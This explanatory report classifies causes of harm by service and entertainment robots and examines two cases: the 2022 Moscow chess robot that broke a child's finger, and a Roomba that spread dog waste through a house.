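# When Home, Service and Entertainment Robots Have Harmed People or Property: Documented Cases and Their Causes

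## How a robot comes to cause harm, and how to tell the causes apart

A service robot does useful tasks for people outside factory production, such as cleaning floors, delivering parcels, guarding a shopping mall or serving food. *Robotics* (2021), the vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a robot in general as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy", meaning a powered machine that can do its tasks to some extent without a person steering it. Robots that dance, kick or play chess for an audience are less clearly service robots, since people can disagree about whether entertaining a crowd is a useful task. This report includes them because they stand as close to the public as serving robots do.

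An incident is an event in which a robot's movement or contact injured a person or pet, or damaged property, including carpets. Near misses do not count. The safety standard for personal care robots, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), has a similar scope. It deals mainly with harm to people but also covers domestic animals and property where appropriate.

This report excludes factory robots, which work mostly behind safety cages and among trained staff, and surgical robots, which are medical devices and which ISO treats as a separate class. It also excludes road vehicles, which belong to the car industry. The International Federation of Robotics, the robot makers' trade body, likewise leaves self-driving passenger vehicles to the car industry in *World Robotics*. The report also leaves out hacked robots, where the attacker is the cause, and staged stunts, where somebody planned the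 contact, because neither shows how a robot goes wrong in ordinary use.

Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, expect more accidents per machine from robots that operate among people than from factory robots. Factories are set up to suit robots, and the people who operate them are trained. A restaurant robot has to work in a space set up for diners, some of whom are small children. The IFR says that where the public is present, indoor delivery robots must anticipate unsafe behaviour by people nearby, for instance by slowing down or stopping.

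### From sensor to motor

Winfield and colleagues describe every robot as having three parts, which collect sensor data, make decisions from the data, and send commands to the motors. They call this a simplification, and dividing the robot into slightly more parts helps when tracing harm. Suppose a serving robot has to carry soup across a restaurant, and a small child is standing between the tables.

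A robot first measures its surroundings. It may use a lidar, which finds distances by timing reflected laser light, a camera that records depth as well as colour, and a bumper that registers contact. Any of these sensors can break, or can work as designed and still return nothing useful, because a child's coat absorbs the light or because the child is shorter than the height at which the laser sweeps. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) describes a panel that examined this problem for a public-library robot with a depth camera and a bumper. The panel used test pieces in place of people and covered nearly all of them in either molleton, a cloth that reflects little light, or denim, which reflects more and is common in public places.

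Software then groups the measurements into objects and may label them as wall, chair or person. At this step it can mislabel the child as a chair. Next the robot places the objects on a stored map of the room and works out its own position on that map. If that position is half a metre off, the map shows the child in the wrong place. *RFM-HRI* (2026), a study of failures in medical robots, uses a miscalculated position as its example of an "error", meaning a wrong internal state that results from an underlying fault.

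A planner now chooses a path that will get the robot to table six quickly without touching anything on the map. If the child is moving, the planner has to predict where she will be in two seconds, and it may be wrong. The task specification may also be incomplete. If it forbids contact but doesn't cover hot liquid, the robot can carry a full bowl within a few inches of her face and still meet the specification. Such outcomes are easy to produce. *SafeCasa* (2026) tested a robot-control model called GR00T N1.5 on six household tasks that involved moving objects between counters, cabinets, sinks and stoves. Dropped objects and collisions occurred both in runs that failed and in runs that completed the task. The dataset labels the completed runs with these events "unsafe-success".

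The last possible source of harm is the motors and the controller that drives them. A wheel can jam even when its commands are correct, and controllers tend to carry out bad commands. According to *Collision-Aware Humanoid Whole-Body Control under Imperfect Tracking Targets* (Gadde, Mailk and colleagues, 2026), most whole-body controllers for humanoid robots are "blind to scene geometry" and follow whatever target motion they receive, even when an error in perception, planning or remote control has made it unsafe.

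A person can step in at any point, either beside the robot or from a distance. Remote control, called teleoperation, may be continuous or start only when the robot signals for help. In *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) watched cleaners at a large European airport take over floor-cleaning robots by hand when the robots got into difficulty among passengers. Someone who takes over may press the wrong button or act too late.

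### Six causes and the tests between them

To decide whether one event caused another, Winfield and colleagues recommend asking whether the second would still have happened without the first (a counterfactual test). Applying this test to each link in the chain above gives six causes.

A *mechanical fault* is a part, such as a motor, wheel, battery, sensor or radio, that stops working as designed. If a robot failed to stop for a child, investigators can replace its lidar with a new one of the same model and recreate the scene. If the robot now stops, the old lidar was faulty. If the new lidar also misses the child, the cause is a *perception failure*, in which working sensors and software do not register something that is there. Glass walls are a typical cause of perception failures.

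In a *misread situation*, the robot registers something but misidentifies it, or wrongly assumes what a person is doing or about to do. The robot's data distinguish this from a perception failure. If they contain no sign of a child who was there, the robot failed to perceive her. It misread the situation if it labelled her as a chair, mapped her half a metre from her real position, or labelled her correctly but expected her to stand still.

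An investigator can then correct the label, the position and the prediction by hand and change nothing else. If the robot now goes round the child, it had misread her. If it carries on as before, it had an *incomplete goal*, meaning that it did what it was set to do, but the task as specified left out something people care about. One could redescribe almost any accident as a failure to specify "and do not hurt anybody", which would make the other categories redundant. The term therefore applies here only if the robot would have done the same harm with a correct picture of the scene.

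A *scripted motion*, a fixed sequence of movements that the robot plays back without checking whether anyone is in the way, would have done the same harm. Rearranging the room helps tell the two causes apart. A robot with an incomplete goal still steers by its surroundings, so its path changes when the furniture is moved, whereas a scripted motion stays the same even when the room is crowded.

*Operator error* means that a person controlling or supervising the robot gives the wrong command, or gives it at the wrong time. It overlaps with scripted motion, because a person starts most scripted routines. The cause is operator error if a child was already within reach when the operator pressed start, and scripted motion if she walked in halfway through the routine. An operator may have little chance to correct a mistake once the routine has started. In *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？*, an article in the Chinese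 business outlet Yicai, 胡 (2026) quotes a rental firm as saying that its show robot could not promptly break off a routine once it had the command.

Older schemes for classifying robot failures are too coarse to tell these causes apart. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) summarises several of them. Carlson and colleagues separated physical failures from human ones, and Honig and Oron-Gilad separated technical failures from interaction failures. Both schemes put a broken motor and a software bug in the same category. ISO's 2014 standard separates the causes better, with headings for poor durability, incorrect autonomous decisions, and localization and navigation errors, but it has none for scripted motion.

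### Reading a person wrongly, or not reading people at all

Misread situations and scripted motions are the hardest causes to tell apart from outside. When a humanoid robot kicks and a child falls, the robot could have mistaken the child for something else only if sensor data affected the kick, but onlookers naturally suppose that it made this mistake.

Dancing and kicking humanoids commonly run a motion tracker, a trained controller that makes the robot's body follow a recorded or generated human movement. In *Bionic Human-Motion Style Transfer for Physically Executable Whole-Body Control of Humanoid Robots* (2026), the researchers convert each movement in advance into a reference for the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree. During the performance the controller receives the robot's own body orientation, joint positions, speeds and recent actions, along with a one-second preview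 of the reference. Fifty times a second it puts out new target positions for the joints. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALERT*, write the general form of such trackers in two steps:

ξₜ = E(sₜ, Mₜ)

aₜ = D(sₜ, ξₜ)

Here sₜ is the state of the robot's body at time t, Mₜ is the reference motion, ξₜ is a summary of the motion to follow, and aₜ is the command to the joints. Neither line has a term for the room or anyone in it, so a robot of this kind cannot misidentify a person or object.

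To fix this, Li and colleagues use a lidar to draw an envelope around each person nearby, then compute from the envelopes how strongly each of 21 points on the robot's body should move away. The result, O_U, becomes a third input to the command, which is now D(sₜ, ξₜ; O_U). Only a robot with this input can misread people, for example by drawing an envelope too small.

In practice, video footage and the presence of sensors can both mislead about the cause. A tracker continuously corrects for the state of the robot's body, so when a foot strikes something, the robot adjusts to keep its balance, and on film this can look like a response to the person. A robot may also carry a lidar but perform a kick without using it. The cause depends on whether sensor data about the surroundings reached the command that moved the limb. If avoidance was running and failed, the harm resulted from a perception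 failure. Zhou Di, an engineer whom 胡 interviewed, warns that crowds easily block a robot's sensors and that avoidance is unreliable when people move about.

The airport robots fall somewhere between misreading people and not reading them at all. Brown and colleagues filmed two models for six hours and found that they got around without hitting anyone. But one robot stopped in the path of a mother and child, then set off again just as they were walking round it, so the mother had to pull her child along almost at a run. Another time, a robot headed for the gap between the first and second person in a café queue. The robots detected people and changed how they moved in response, which suggests that they read people more than a dancing humanoid does, although software with no notion of a queue arguably cannot misread one. A robot that steers round a person's current position is in effect assuming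 that the person will stay there.

The second view seems better, and the coding is based on it. If the robot's movement depended on having detected a person, and the robot misjudged what that person was or would do, the cause is a misread situation. If anything, this rule counts too many cases as misreadings, and a reader who prefers the first view can subtract cases of this type from the total.

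### Why footage seldom settles the matter

A phone video of the serving robot rolling into the child would be compatible with all six causes. They differ in what happened inside the machine, so the place to look is the event log, the robot's record of sensor readings, decisions and commands.

| Cause | What a full event log would hold at the moment of contact |
|---|---|
| Mechanical fault | A dead sensor channel, or a stop command that the wheels did not carry out |
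| Perception failure | Live sensor data with no object where the child stood |
| Misread situation | An object there, with a wrong label, position or predicted path |
| Incomplete goal | A correct picture of the child and a plan that met every condition of the task |
| Scripted motion | Joint commands that follow the stored routine, with no input from the surroundings |
| Operator error | A human command that started the movement |

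Few robots keep a complete log of their operation. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft open standard for one, modelled on the flight recorder. An invented case in the 2020 paper shows why such a log matters. An elderly woman falls at home and her robot raises no alarm. A paramedic remembers the robot moving about aimlessly, but the log shows that it had kept losing its connection to the sensors in the flat and had been asking aloud for help.

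Watching footage carefully is not enough to establish why a robot caused harm. For *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026), two coders labelled 126 events involving humanoids, half of them from online videos. Their agreement on precursors, the warning signs that come before an accident, was 0.86 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But coders can agree that a robot failed to slow down without knowing why. 方 (2026) reaches the same conclusion about footage in *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？*, a People's Daily article on who is liable when a restaurant delivery robot injures a child, and adds that the companies usually hold the logs.

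### Rules for coding a case

Each incident gets one primary cause, whichever of the six started the harmful movement. Anything that allowed the harm without starting it, such as a missing barrier, cover, warning or attendant, is a contributing condition, and a case may have several. At a Shenzhen trade fair in 2016, for example, a staff member pressed the forward button instead of the back button and sent a robot into a glass panel (方). The wrong button press is the primary cause, and the robot's open visor, which had switched off its obstacle sensing, is a contributing condition.

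Assigning each case a single cause makes it possible to count cases by cause, but it leaves out information, because real accidents probably have several causes. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, assigned an average of 3.78 technical causes to each of the first 41 incidents they examined. Listing the contributing conditions for each case preserves some of the information that a single cause omits.

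Each case also gets one grade for the strength of the evidence about its cause. Strong evidence is a log, an official finding or a technical admission by the maker. Medium evidence is video with consistent testimony, and weak evidence is one party's account. A hospital record can prove that a bone was broken while the evidence for what caused it remains weak. A maker's claim that the operator was at fault counts as one party's account. Such claims warrant suspicion, as Winfield and colleagues cite research on "moral crumple zones", situations in which human operators take the blame for errors that were not entirely in their control.

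When the record is not enough to identify the cause, the entry is "undetermined". Pittaras and McGregor instead marked each of their labels "known" or "potential", and slightly more than half were potential. Their approach makes good use of expert judgement, but in a count of causes the coder's expectations would affect the total. A weak grade therefore requires at least one account that points to a particular cause and that nothing else in the record contradicts. If the accounts conflict, or nobody has offered one, the cause stays undetermined, with a note of any candidates that the evidence rules out.

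## The chess robot that broke a boy's finger in Moscow, 2022

On 19 July 2022, a robot arm at the Moscow Open chess tournament came down on the hand of a seven-year-old boy who was playing against it and broke one of his fingers. Baza, a Russian news channel on Telegram, published a video two days later, and chess officials soon gave their explanations to state news agencies. It is still unclear which movement the arm was making when it hurt him, so the cause is also unclear.

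### A fast arm with no view of the board

Konstantin Kosteniuk, a former Air Force engineer whose daughter Alexandra was women's world champion, built the arm in 2006, according to The Moscow Times' *Dvorkovich, Chess Robot Go 1-1*, a report on a 2010 exhibition. The arm is about a metre high and swings among three boards, so it can play three people at once. Assembly's *How to Conduct a Robot Risk Assessment*, a trade article that opens with the Moscow accident, describes a tabletop robot with six axes of movement and a two-finger gripper. In Chess in Translation's *Kramnik and the robot* (2010), the grandmaster Sergey Shipov says the robot was running Rybka, an ordinary chess program, when he played a match against it.

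The robot's sensing ability matters more here than its chess skill. In 2010 it had no camera or other optical device, according to New Atlas' *'Chess Terminator' robot takes on former champ Kramnik in blitz match*. Sensors in the pieces detected when someone moved one, and the robot responded.

Its behaviour that year fits this description. At the exhibition The Moscow Times covered, someone had swapped the robot's king and queen. The robot played on and soon lost the queen, which suggests that its sensors detected whether a square was occupied but not which piece was on it. In another game it froze while gripping a pawn. One of its three opponents that evening was a seven-year-old girl, so the robot was already playing against children twelve years before the accident.

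In November 2010 the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik played the robot in Moscow. He put a pawn halfway between two squares, and the robot stopped for a while. Later, when it paused again, he held out his hand to offer a draw. McGourty reports in *Chess robot breaks boy's finger*, on chess24, that the robot carried on with its move and Kramnik had to pull his hand away very fast. New Atlas wrote that the robot very nearly took off his hand, but a reader who had watched the same video called that "not even remotely true". Nobody was hurt, but anyone watching could see that the arm would keep moving with a hand in its way.

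The robot's makers also had reasons to make it fast. Shipov had won some of his games because the robot ran out of time, and he said they had since sped it up. Arkady Dvorkovich, a Kremlin adviser who played it in 2010, said the exhibition was meant to show how fast such devices could go. Arms of this kind could alarm adults at close range. *Chesska defends World Champion title for Robot Chess* (Mukhamedov, 2012) reports that when the grandmaster Alexander Grischuk played a larger company's entry in 2012, an arm from the German manufacturer KUKA, he jerked back every time it moved near him.

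### The gap in the middle of a capture

A robot arm with a single gripper needs two movements to capture a chess piece, whereas a person can remove the piece and set down their own in one sweep of the hand. If the robot's queen on d8 takes a queen on d1, for example, the arm first lifts the opponent's queen from d1 and drops it beside the board. It then picks up its own queen from d8 and places it on d1. Between these movements d1 is empty, although the opponent already knows that the robot's queen will go there.

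McGourty reports that the boy recaptured on d1 in that gap, forgetting that the robot still had to put its own piece there. He recaptured with a rook, according to NBC's description of the video, cited in All That's Interesting's *Russian Chess Robot Breaks Its Seven-Year-Old Opponent’s Finger During A Match* (2022). (The queens above are only an illustration, but exchanges of queens on d1 that end with a rook recapturing are very common.) His mistake is understandable, since Baza ranked him among Moscow's 30 best players under nine, and players that strong often decide on an obvious recapture before the opponent's piece lands. He may also have been short of time, as Sergey Smagin, vice-president of the Russian Chess Federation, suggested in The Moscow Times' *Russian Chess-Playing Robot Breaks Child Prodigy’s Finger* (2022).

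The arm then held his finger for several seconds, according to the Guardian report that The Irish Times ran as *Chess robot grabs and breaks finger of seven-year-old opponent* (2022), or for about 15 seconds, according to The Washington Times (2022). A woman and then three men rushed in and freed him, according to the Guardian report. Information Age's *Chess robot broke finger of child opponent* (2022) adds that the robot's minders were frantically pressing buttons on a tablet. If the tablet had a release command, it did not work before the adults pried him loose by hand.

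The boy played the next day with his finger in a cast and finished the tournament, with volunteers writing down his moves. ChessTech's *Robot squeezes finger* (2022) calls the reports of a broken finger false but gives no source. Sergey Lazarev, president of the Moscow Chess Federation, told the news agency TASS that the robot did break it, and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate, since the federation had rented the robot. The incident would still count as an injury if the robot had only squeezed the finger.

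### Placing a piece or picking one up

On one account, the robot was finishing a capture. It had removed the boy's piece and then set down its own on a square that now held a rook with his finger on it. McGourty implies this, as does Bolding (2022) in *A chess-playing robot broke a kid's finger*. Bolding writes that the player moved before the robot had finished moving its own piece, but adds that the robot may have misread the situation instead.

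The other account is that the arm came down to pick something up. In the most popular version, the robot mistook the finger for a chess piece. Monash Lens' *A robot breaks a seven-year-old’s finger* mentions this explanation without endorsing it. A robot with the 2010 equipment could not have made this mistake, because it had no camera to see a finger and a finger contains no sensor for it to detect. Kosteniuk could have added a camera by 2022, but nobody has reported that.

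A better explanation is that the arm reached for the boy's rook and caught his finger, which was still on it. Smagin said the robot was apparently trying to pick up another piece, according to Silicon UK's *Chess-Playing Robot Breaks Boy's Finger*, and The Washington Times describes the video the same way. Ryan Calo, a scholar of robot law, similarly thinks the robot was reaching for a piece and caught the hand, according to WYSU's *Are robots masters of strategy, and also grudges?* (2022).

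Electropages' *Chess robot breaks child’s finger in clear sore loser move* (2022) suggests that the boy's sudden move, made while the robot was capturing a piece, may have triggered a routine at the wrong time, so that the arm went to collect the piece he was still holding. Electropages assumes the robot used a camera, but the explanation works equally well with sensors in the pieces. The software may check that a captured piece has gone before it brings in the robot's own. If the sensors can't tell pieces apart, a rook that arrives on d1 just after the captured piece has left would look like a failed removal, and the obvious response would be to repeat the removal. This is conjecture, but it doesn't require an unusual fault.

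Descriptions of the video do not settle whether the robot was picking up a piece or placing one when it caught the boy's finger. They agree that the robot removed a piece, the boy moved early, and the arm came down on his hand, but they differ on the contact itself. The Guardian report has the finger "pinched" and Information Age has the arm clamping down on it, which fits a gripper closing to pick something up. Digital Trends' *Chess-playing robot breaks child’s finger during game* has the arm apparently pinning the finger to the board, which fits an arm pressing a piece down. A gripper about to place a piece is already closed around it and should open on arrival, so the placement account makes a squeeze harder to explain, though a finger could wedge between the piece and the jaws. FOX 9's *Russian chess robot breaks child's finger during Moscow match* (2022) notes that the arm did not appear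 to twist or make any other severe movement once it had the finger, which is compatible with both accounts.

NBC's account of the timing slightly favours the second explanation. If the boy put his rook down before the arm had withdrawn, and the arm then descended again, it may not have had time to fetch its own piece from elsewhere on the board. A careful study of the footage could test this if it showed whether the arm visited another square before coming down on the boy's hand, and whether it was holding a piece at that moment.

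The robot's log would give a quicker answer, because it should show whether the last command before the contact was to place a piece on d1 or to pick one up from it. It should also contain the board's readings and show whether anything from the tablet reached the gripper. Kosteniuk does not appear to have published a log or publicly explained the accident in Russian or English. The closest thing to a technical explanation from Russian chess came from the grandmaster Sergey Karjakin, who attributed the accident to "some kind of software error or something".

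### The rule about waiting

Russian chess officials mostly blamed the boy. "There are certain safety rules and the child, apparently, violated them," said Smagin, who called the robot "absolutely safe". Lazarev said that the boy had hurried when he should have given the robot time to answer. He also maintained that the children had been told to wait until the robot finished its moves, according to Information Age. But Smagin remarked that "apparently, children need to be warned", which seems inconsistent with Lazarev's account.

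Even if they had, the defence is weak. The rule requires a seven-year-old in a fast game to hold back a reply he has already worked out every time the robot captures a piece. A child will break such a rule sooner or later, and whoever sets up the game can foresee that. Maria O'Sullivan, a law lecturer at Monash University, told Information Age that even ordinary machinery has mechanisms that sense when something is wrong and shut it down, and that this robot did not appear to have one. Moving too early is a minor error, which in a game between two people leads to a reprimand or perhaps a lost game. The idea of a moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for a machine's failure, seems to apply to young players as well as operators.

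Lazarev did not blame only the boy. He said that the robot's operators would have to think about strengthening protection, and he made another remark about them that has been translated in two ways. Bolding gives it as "Apparently, the operators overlooked it", while Angelova and McCluskey (2022), in *Chess-playing robot breaks boy's finger at Moscow tournament*, report that the operators overlooked "some flaws". In the first version the operators failed to watch the game, and in the second they missed a defect in the robot. Neither version describes them giving a wrong command. Lazarev also stressed that the federation had only rented the robot, so he had an interest in who was blamed.

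The officials also defended the robot by its record, with Smagin saying that it had played for 15 years and that this was its first accident. That may well be true, but he did not say how many games it had played. The accident required an opponent to reply to a capture on the same square within a second or two. Grandmasters who have been told how the robot works may almost never do that. If so, 15 years of exhibitions are weak evidence that the robot is safe with competitive children. The record also includes Kramnik's game, in which he escaped because he pulled his hand back in time.

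That game could also matter in a legal case. The boy's parents reportedly contacted the public prosecutor's office, but no prosecution, judgment or settlement appears to have been made public. Monash Lens considers how the case would go in Australia, where the manufacturer would ordinarily be liable. The manufacturer could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given what was known when it supplied the robot, or that the customer had used the robot in a way the manufacturer did not intend. The first argument would be hard to make for a robot that had continued its move towards a former world champion's outstretched hand in front of cameras, at least if it was supplied after 2010.

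### What would have prevented the injury

The cheapest safeguard would have used sensors that the robot already had. During a capture, only the two pieces the robot is moving should change position. If the sensors detect any other change, such as a rook arriving on d1, the arm should stop. Kramnik's misplaced pawn made the robot freeze in 2010, so it already halted at some board positions that made no sense. It is unknown whether it also checked the board during a move. This safeguard would trigger only once a piece lands, with the player's hand already on the square, so the arm would have to be high enough or slow enough to brake in time. It also would not protect an empty hand like Kramnik's.

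A hand detector would cover both situations. It could be a row of infrared beams along the player's edge of the board, since the player's hand has to cross that edge and the arm can come in from the other side. The arm would wait while anything blocked a beam. A camera above the board could also work, but only if its software looks for hands. For a university thesis, Tan built a chess robot that used a camera over the board to detect the human player's moves. Such a system can detect that a rook has moved from a1 to d1 without detecting the hand that moved it.

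Limits on force would not have kept the arm away from the boy, but they could have turned a fracture into a fright. A chess piece needs very little grip. If two jaws lift a piece of mass m with an upward acceleration a, each has to press with a force of at least

F = m(g + a) / 2μ

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the coefficient of friction between jaw and piece. For a 50-gram piece, a friction coefficient of 0.3 and a violent upward acceleration of 20 metres per second squared, F comes to about 2.5 newtons, roughly the weight of a pack of butter. These are illustrative values, not measurements of Kosteniuk's robot. But a gripper that could manage no more than four times that force would still hold every piece on the board, and it would be very unlikely to break a finger.

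The arm needs its own force limit because, according to the account that the robot was placing a piece, the injury came from the arm pressing down, not from the jaws. The height at which a piece should touch the board is known, so if the arm meets resistance a few centimetres higher, something is in the way.

In either case, the robot should do more than stop after an unexpected contact. The gripper should open and the arm should back off, or at least go slack enough for a person to push it away. An arm that stops with its gripper closed, or with its weight on a finger, keeps the finger trapped, and this may be what the adults were struggling against.

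Telling children to wait, apparently the only one of these measures in use that day, comes last because it alone depends on the child.

### Coding the case

The cause is undetermined. Witnesses and commentators have offered two explanations, all apparently based on the same short video. If the arm was placing its own piece, it was carrying out a scripted motion. The chess program had chosen the move, but once the arm started, it could not detect a hand or respond to anything else around the board. If the arm was reaching for the rook, the robot misread the situation, treating the rook as a piece to remove while the boy was still making his next move with his finger on it.

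There is little evidence for the other causes. A mechanical fault is unlikely because the arm went accurately to the right square and nobody has reported a broken part. No account describes an operator giving a command before the contact. The robot apparently did not detect the boy's hand at all, so the case does not fit the incomplete goal category, even though nobody had told the robot to avoid fingers. That category covers robots that would have done the same harm if they had perceived the scene correctly.

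The evidence that the robot injured the boy is much stronger than the evidence about why. Several conditions contributed: the robot had no apparent hand detection or force limit, its makers had tuned the arm for speed, a safety rule relied on a child being patient, and the minders could not release the gripper quickly.

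## Robot vacuums that spread pet waste through the house

In August 2016, a Roomba, a disc-shaped robot vacuum, spread pet waste through a house in Arkansas. Its maker, iRobot, readily admitted that this happened often.

Jesse Newton of Little Rock had set his Roomba to start at 1.30 a.m., while his family slept. His puppy, Evie, defecated in the living room after everyone had gone to bed, according to ABC11's *Man shares horrifying tale after Roomba vacuum tracks poop across home* (2016). She had apparently never done so there before, according to The Next Web's *A Roomba tried to vacuum dog poop* (2016). The Roomba ran over the mess on the rug and kept cleaning.

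Newton described the result in a Facebook post with a hand-drawn diagram. KTVU's *Dad's post about dog poop, Roomba vacuum goes viral* lists floorboards, furniture legs, carpets, rugs and the children's toy boxes among the places the waste reached. In Fox News' *The strange tale of the Roomba 'pooptastrophe'*, Newton says the wheels left "25-foot poop trails".

He wrote the post to be funny and may have exaggerated, but iRobot did not dispute it. "Quite honestly, we see this a lot," a spokesman told the Guardian, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Creators of the Roomba Admit That It Smears Shit Around People's Homes*. The company advised owners not to schedule the vacuum if a dog might make such a mess. Another owner threw out a rug, some power cords and the Roomba itself, according to CNN's *The new Roomba uses AI to avoid smearing dog poop*.

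### Why the robot did not turn away

A Roomba of that period had few ways to sense its surroundings. It used infrared sensors to detect obstacles, drops such as stairs, and the perimeter of the area, according to *A Control Strategy for an Autonomous Robotic Vacuum Cleaner for Solar Panels* (2014). It also had a movable front bumper. Lanctot (2025) explains in *Our Robot Vacuum Tests* that such a bumper triggers when something heavy pushes it in, and that simple light sensors detect only large objects at close range. Many Roombas also had a dirt sensor, which registered particles hitting a plate inside the machine and made the robot spend longer on that patch.

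A small pile of dog waste doesn't trigger any of the responses that would steer the robot away. It is too low to register as furniture and too soft to push in the bumper, and it isn't a drop in the floor. If the dirt sensor reacted at all, it would have kept the robot there longer. According to KitGuru, the Roomba was not very good at spotting obstacles that did not impede its motion.

Robot vacuums are built to drive over low, soft objects because they otherwise couldn't get onto rugs. *iRobot Roomba j7+ vs Roomba i1*, a comparison by the product-testing site RTINGS, reports that both of these later Roombas climb over barriers 1.9 centimetres high.

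When the robot drives onto the pile, its rotating brushes fling some of the waste outwards, and the rest sticks to the brushes and wheel treads. A Roomba wheel is roughly 7 centimetres across, so it turns about 35 times in 25 feet, pressing its dirty tread onto the floor with each turn. Because a vacuum has to cover all the floor it can reach, it can spread the waste throughout that area.

### A successful run by the robot's own measure

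Nothing suggests that Newton's Roomba was broken. It started on time and covered the floor as he had set it to. The trouble was that covering the floor counted as doing the job well, even if the robot spread pet waste along the way.

Suppose a robot vacuum is cleaning a 20-square-metre room, and keeping a safe distance from a pile of pet waste would leave 0.1 square metres uncleaned. The robot would cover 99.5% of the floor if it avoided the pile and 100% if it drove through it. These figures are invented, but driving through the pile would give higher coverage in any room. If the task measures only coverage, the run that ruins the rug therefore scores better. Coverage is normally a good proxy for what owners want because a vacuum normally removes dirt. It fails when the vacuum spreads dirt, because it doesn't measure whether the floor is clean after the robot has passed.

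Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, use what seems to be the same incident, though they place it in Florida. They call the smearing a negative side effect, meaning an undesired effect that comes on top of the intended ones. In their view the robot was doing its task, "perhaps optimally with respect to the information provided to it". They also describe a way to make such a task more complete. The robot puts its assigned task first but may give up a limited amount of it to reduce side effects. In symbols, it should choose the way of cleaning π that

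minimises N(π), subject to V(π) ≥ V* − δ

where V(π) is how well the robot does the assigned task, V* is the best score it could get, N(π) is the expected penalty for side effects, and δ is the slack, the amount of the task it may sacrifice. In the invented room, a slack of 0.5% of the floor is enough to save the rug. With no slack, the robot has to drive through the pile even if it knows exactly how bad that is.

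Newton's Roomba had no penalty for side effects. Saisubramanian and colleagues think designers cannot anticipate every side effect, so they propose that the robot learn the penalty from people's feedback after it goes on sale. They warn that their method does not suit dangerous side effects, because it still ranks the task above avoiding harm. It seems reasonable for soiled carpets.

### The camera and the Play-Doh

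In 2016 iRobot had no system for detecting pet waste and was only considering one, according to Fox News. It took another five years to bring one to market. Apartment Therapy's *Good News* reports that the company first tried pressure and odour sensors, and turned to image recognition when those did not work.

iRobot responded with the Roomba j7+, which went on sale in September 2021 for $849 with a front camera facing the floor. To train its software to recognise pet waste, the company collected photographs of real droppings and Play-Doh models, and employees photographed their own pets' waste from different angles. Popular Science's *The newest Roomba is finally smart enough to avoid pet poop* quotes an interview in which Colin Angle, then chief executive, put the number of Play-Doh models at "many, many thousands". SlashGear reports only hundreds of models, and says the full training set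 had about a million images, including cables, shoes and socks.

The j7+ steers round waste it recognises and sends the owner a picture. It also sends pictures of obstacles it does not recognise, and the owner can tell it to carry on or take another path. This is a modest version of the feedback that Saisubramanian and colleagues recommend, but owners cannot give it if the robot runs while they are asleep, for example at 1.30 a.m.

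iRobot backed the feature with a guarantee, the Pet Owner Official Promise, or P.O.O.P. Under the American terms in iRobot's *Introducing our promise to you & your pets*, the company replaces a j7+ that fails to avoid pet waste within a year of purchase. The promise applies only to solid waste from cats or dogs, and it covers the robot but not the rug. The Australian terms, which now extend to ten models, add that the owner must have obstacle detection switched on. iRobot also warns there that detection is inactive while the robot makes its first map of the home, so the owner has to clear the floor for that run.

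### How well vacuums avoid waste now

RTINGS added an avoidance test in April 2025 to check makers' claims. Jakab (2025) reports in *Test Bench 1.0* that RTINGS retested 35 models. Carpet covers half the test room. Testers put shoes, socks, cables, a steel pet bowl and two small piles of fake waste in fixed places, with one pile on bare floor and the other on carpet. Each robot makes three runs, and the worst one determines its score. Any contact with the waste counts as a failure, since even a brief touch could leave the owner with a nasty cleanup.

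The j7+ avoided 93% of the obstacles on the bare floor and 58% of those on carpet, and it always avoided the waste. The Roomba i1, which has simple light sensors and no object recognition, avoided none on either surface. In its *iRobot Roomba 105 Robot Vacuum Review* (January 2026), RTINGS found that this newer entry-level model also avoided none of the obstacles. Testers had to step in for 46% of those on the bare floor.

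The j7+'s perfect record with the waste is limited evidence of its reliability, because two piles and three runs make only six encounters. A robot that hit waste one time in five would still have about a one-in-four chance of avoiding it in all six (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). The replacement promise is some further evidence that the j7+ does better than that, because replacing robots at such a failure rate would have been very expensive for iRobot.

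CNET's laboratory focuses more on waste, using fake droppings for three of its six obstacles. One lies in the middle of the room, one where the robot can approach from half of all directions, and one in a corner. The other obstacles are a lamp cord, a pet toy and a sock. The laboratory tests each robot three times on every arrangement. Techwalla's *How Robot Vacuums Are Tested* reports that seven of the first 24 models avoided none of the six obstacles, including the 3i S10 Ultra, whose maker had advertised "perfect obstacle avoidance". The SwitchBot S20 avoided five but got waste wrapped round a wheel.

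The results for CNET's recommended models are just as uneven. The Roomba 205, another iRobot model that the promise doesn't cover, avoided only the dropping in the corner, according to Kumar in *Best Robot Vacuums*. Waste wrapped round its wheel, and CNET had to stop the test. The same robot picked up 99.27% of the sand on hardwood, the best result of any model tested. The Yeedi M14 Plus avoided all the waste except the dropping in the corner.

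The corner directly tests how much margin a robot leaves around obstacles, because a robot that avoids the dropping there has to leave the corner dirty. The *iRobot Roomba j7+ Robot Vacuum Review* (2021), which RTINGS has since updated, finds that even in the open the j7+ keeps so far from obstacles that it misses some floor around them. Adrian Dunkley, an AI researcher quoted by Techwalla, says that makers deliberately relax the thresholds for avoidance to get better cleaning. If so, some of the robots that ran over the waste may have been set to accept a slightly higher risk of collision in order to clean slightly more floor.

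The best models no longer seem to sacrifice much cleaning performance for obstacle avoidance. Vacuum Wars' *The Best Robot Vacuum Obstacle Avoidance in 2026* ranks robots on a course of 24 objects, including simulated waste. In autumn 2026 the Eufy Omni S2 avoided all 24, and the next four models avoided 23 each. Two of those four also removed more than 90% of the sand embedded in carpet. But the ranking shows only the top performers and does not give separate results for waste. Vacuum Wars still tells owners to clean up pet accidents before a run.

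### What recognition leaves open

Teaching a vacuum to recognise solid droppings fixes the most notorious version of the problem, at least in robots with the right camera. Liquids are harder to detect because urine and vomit have no fixed shape and may hardly stand out from the floor. Vacuum Wars lists low contrast among the conditions that are difficult for cameras, and iRobot's promise excludes liquids. Many current robots also mop, so a puddle that the camera misses could spread as far as Evie's accident did.

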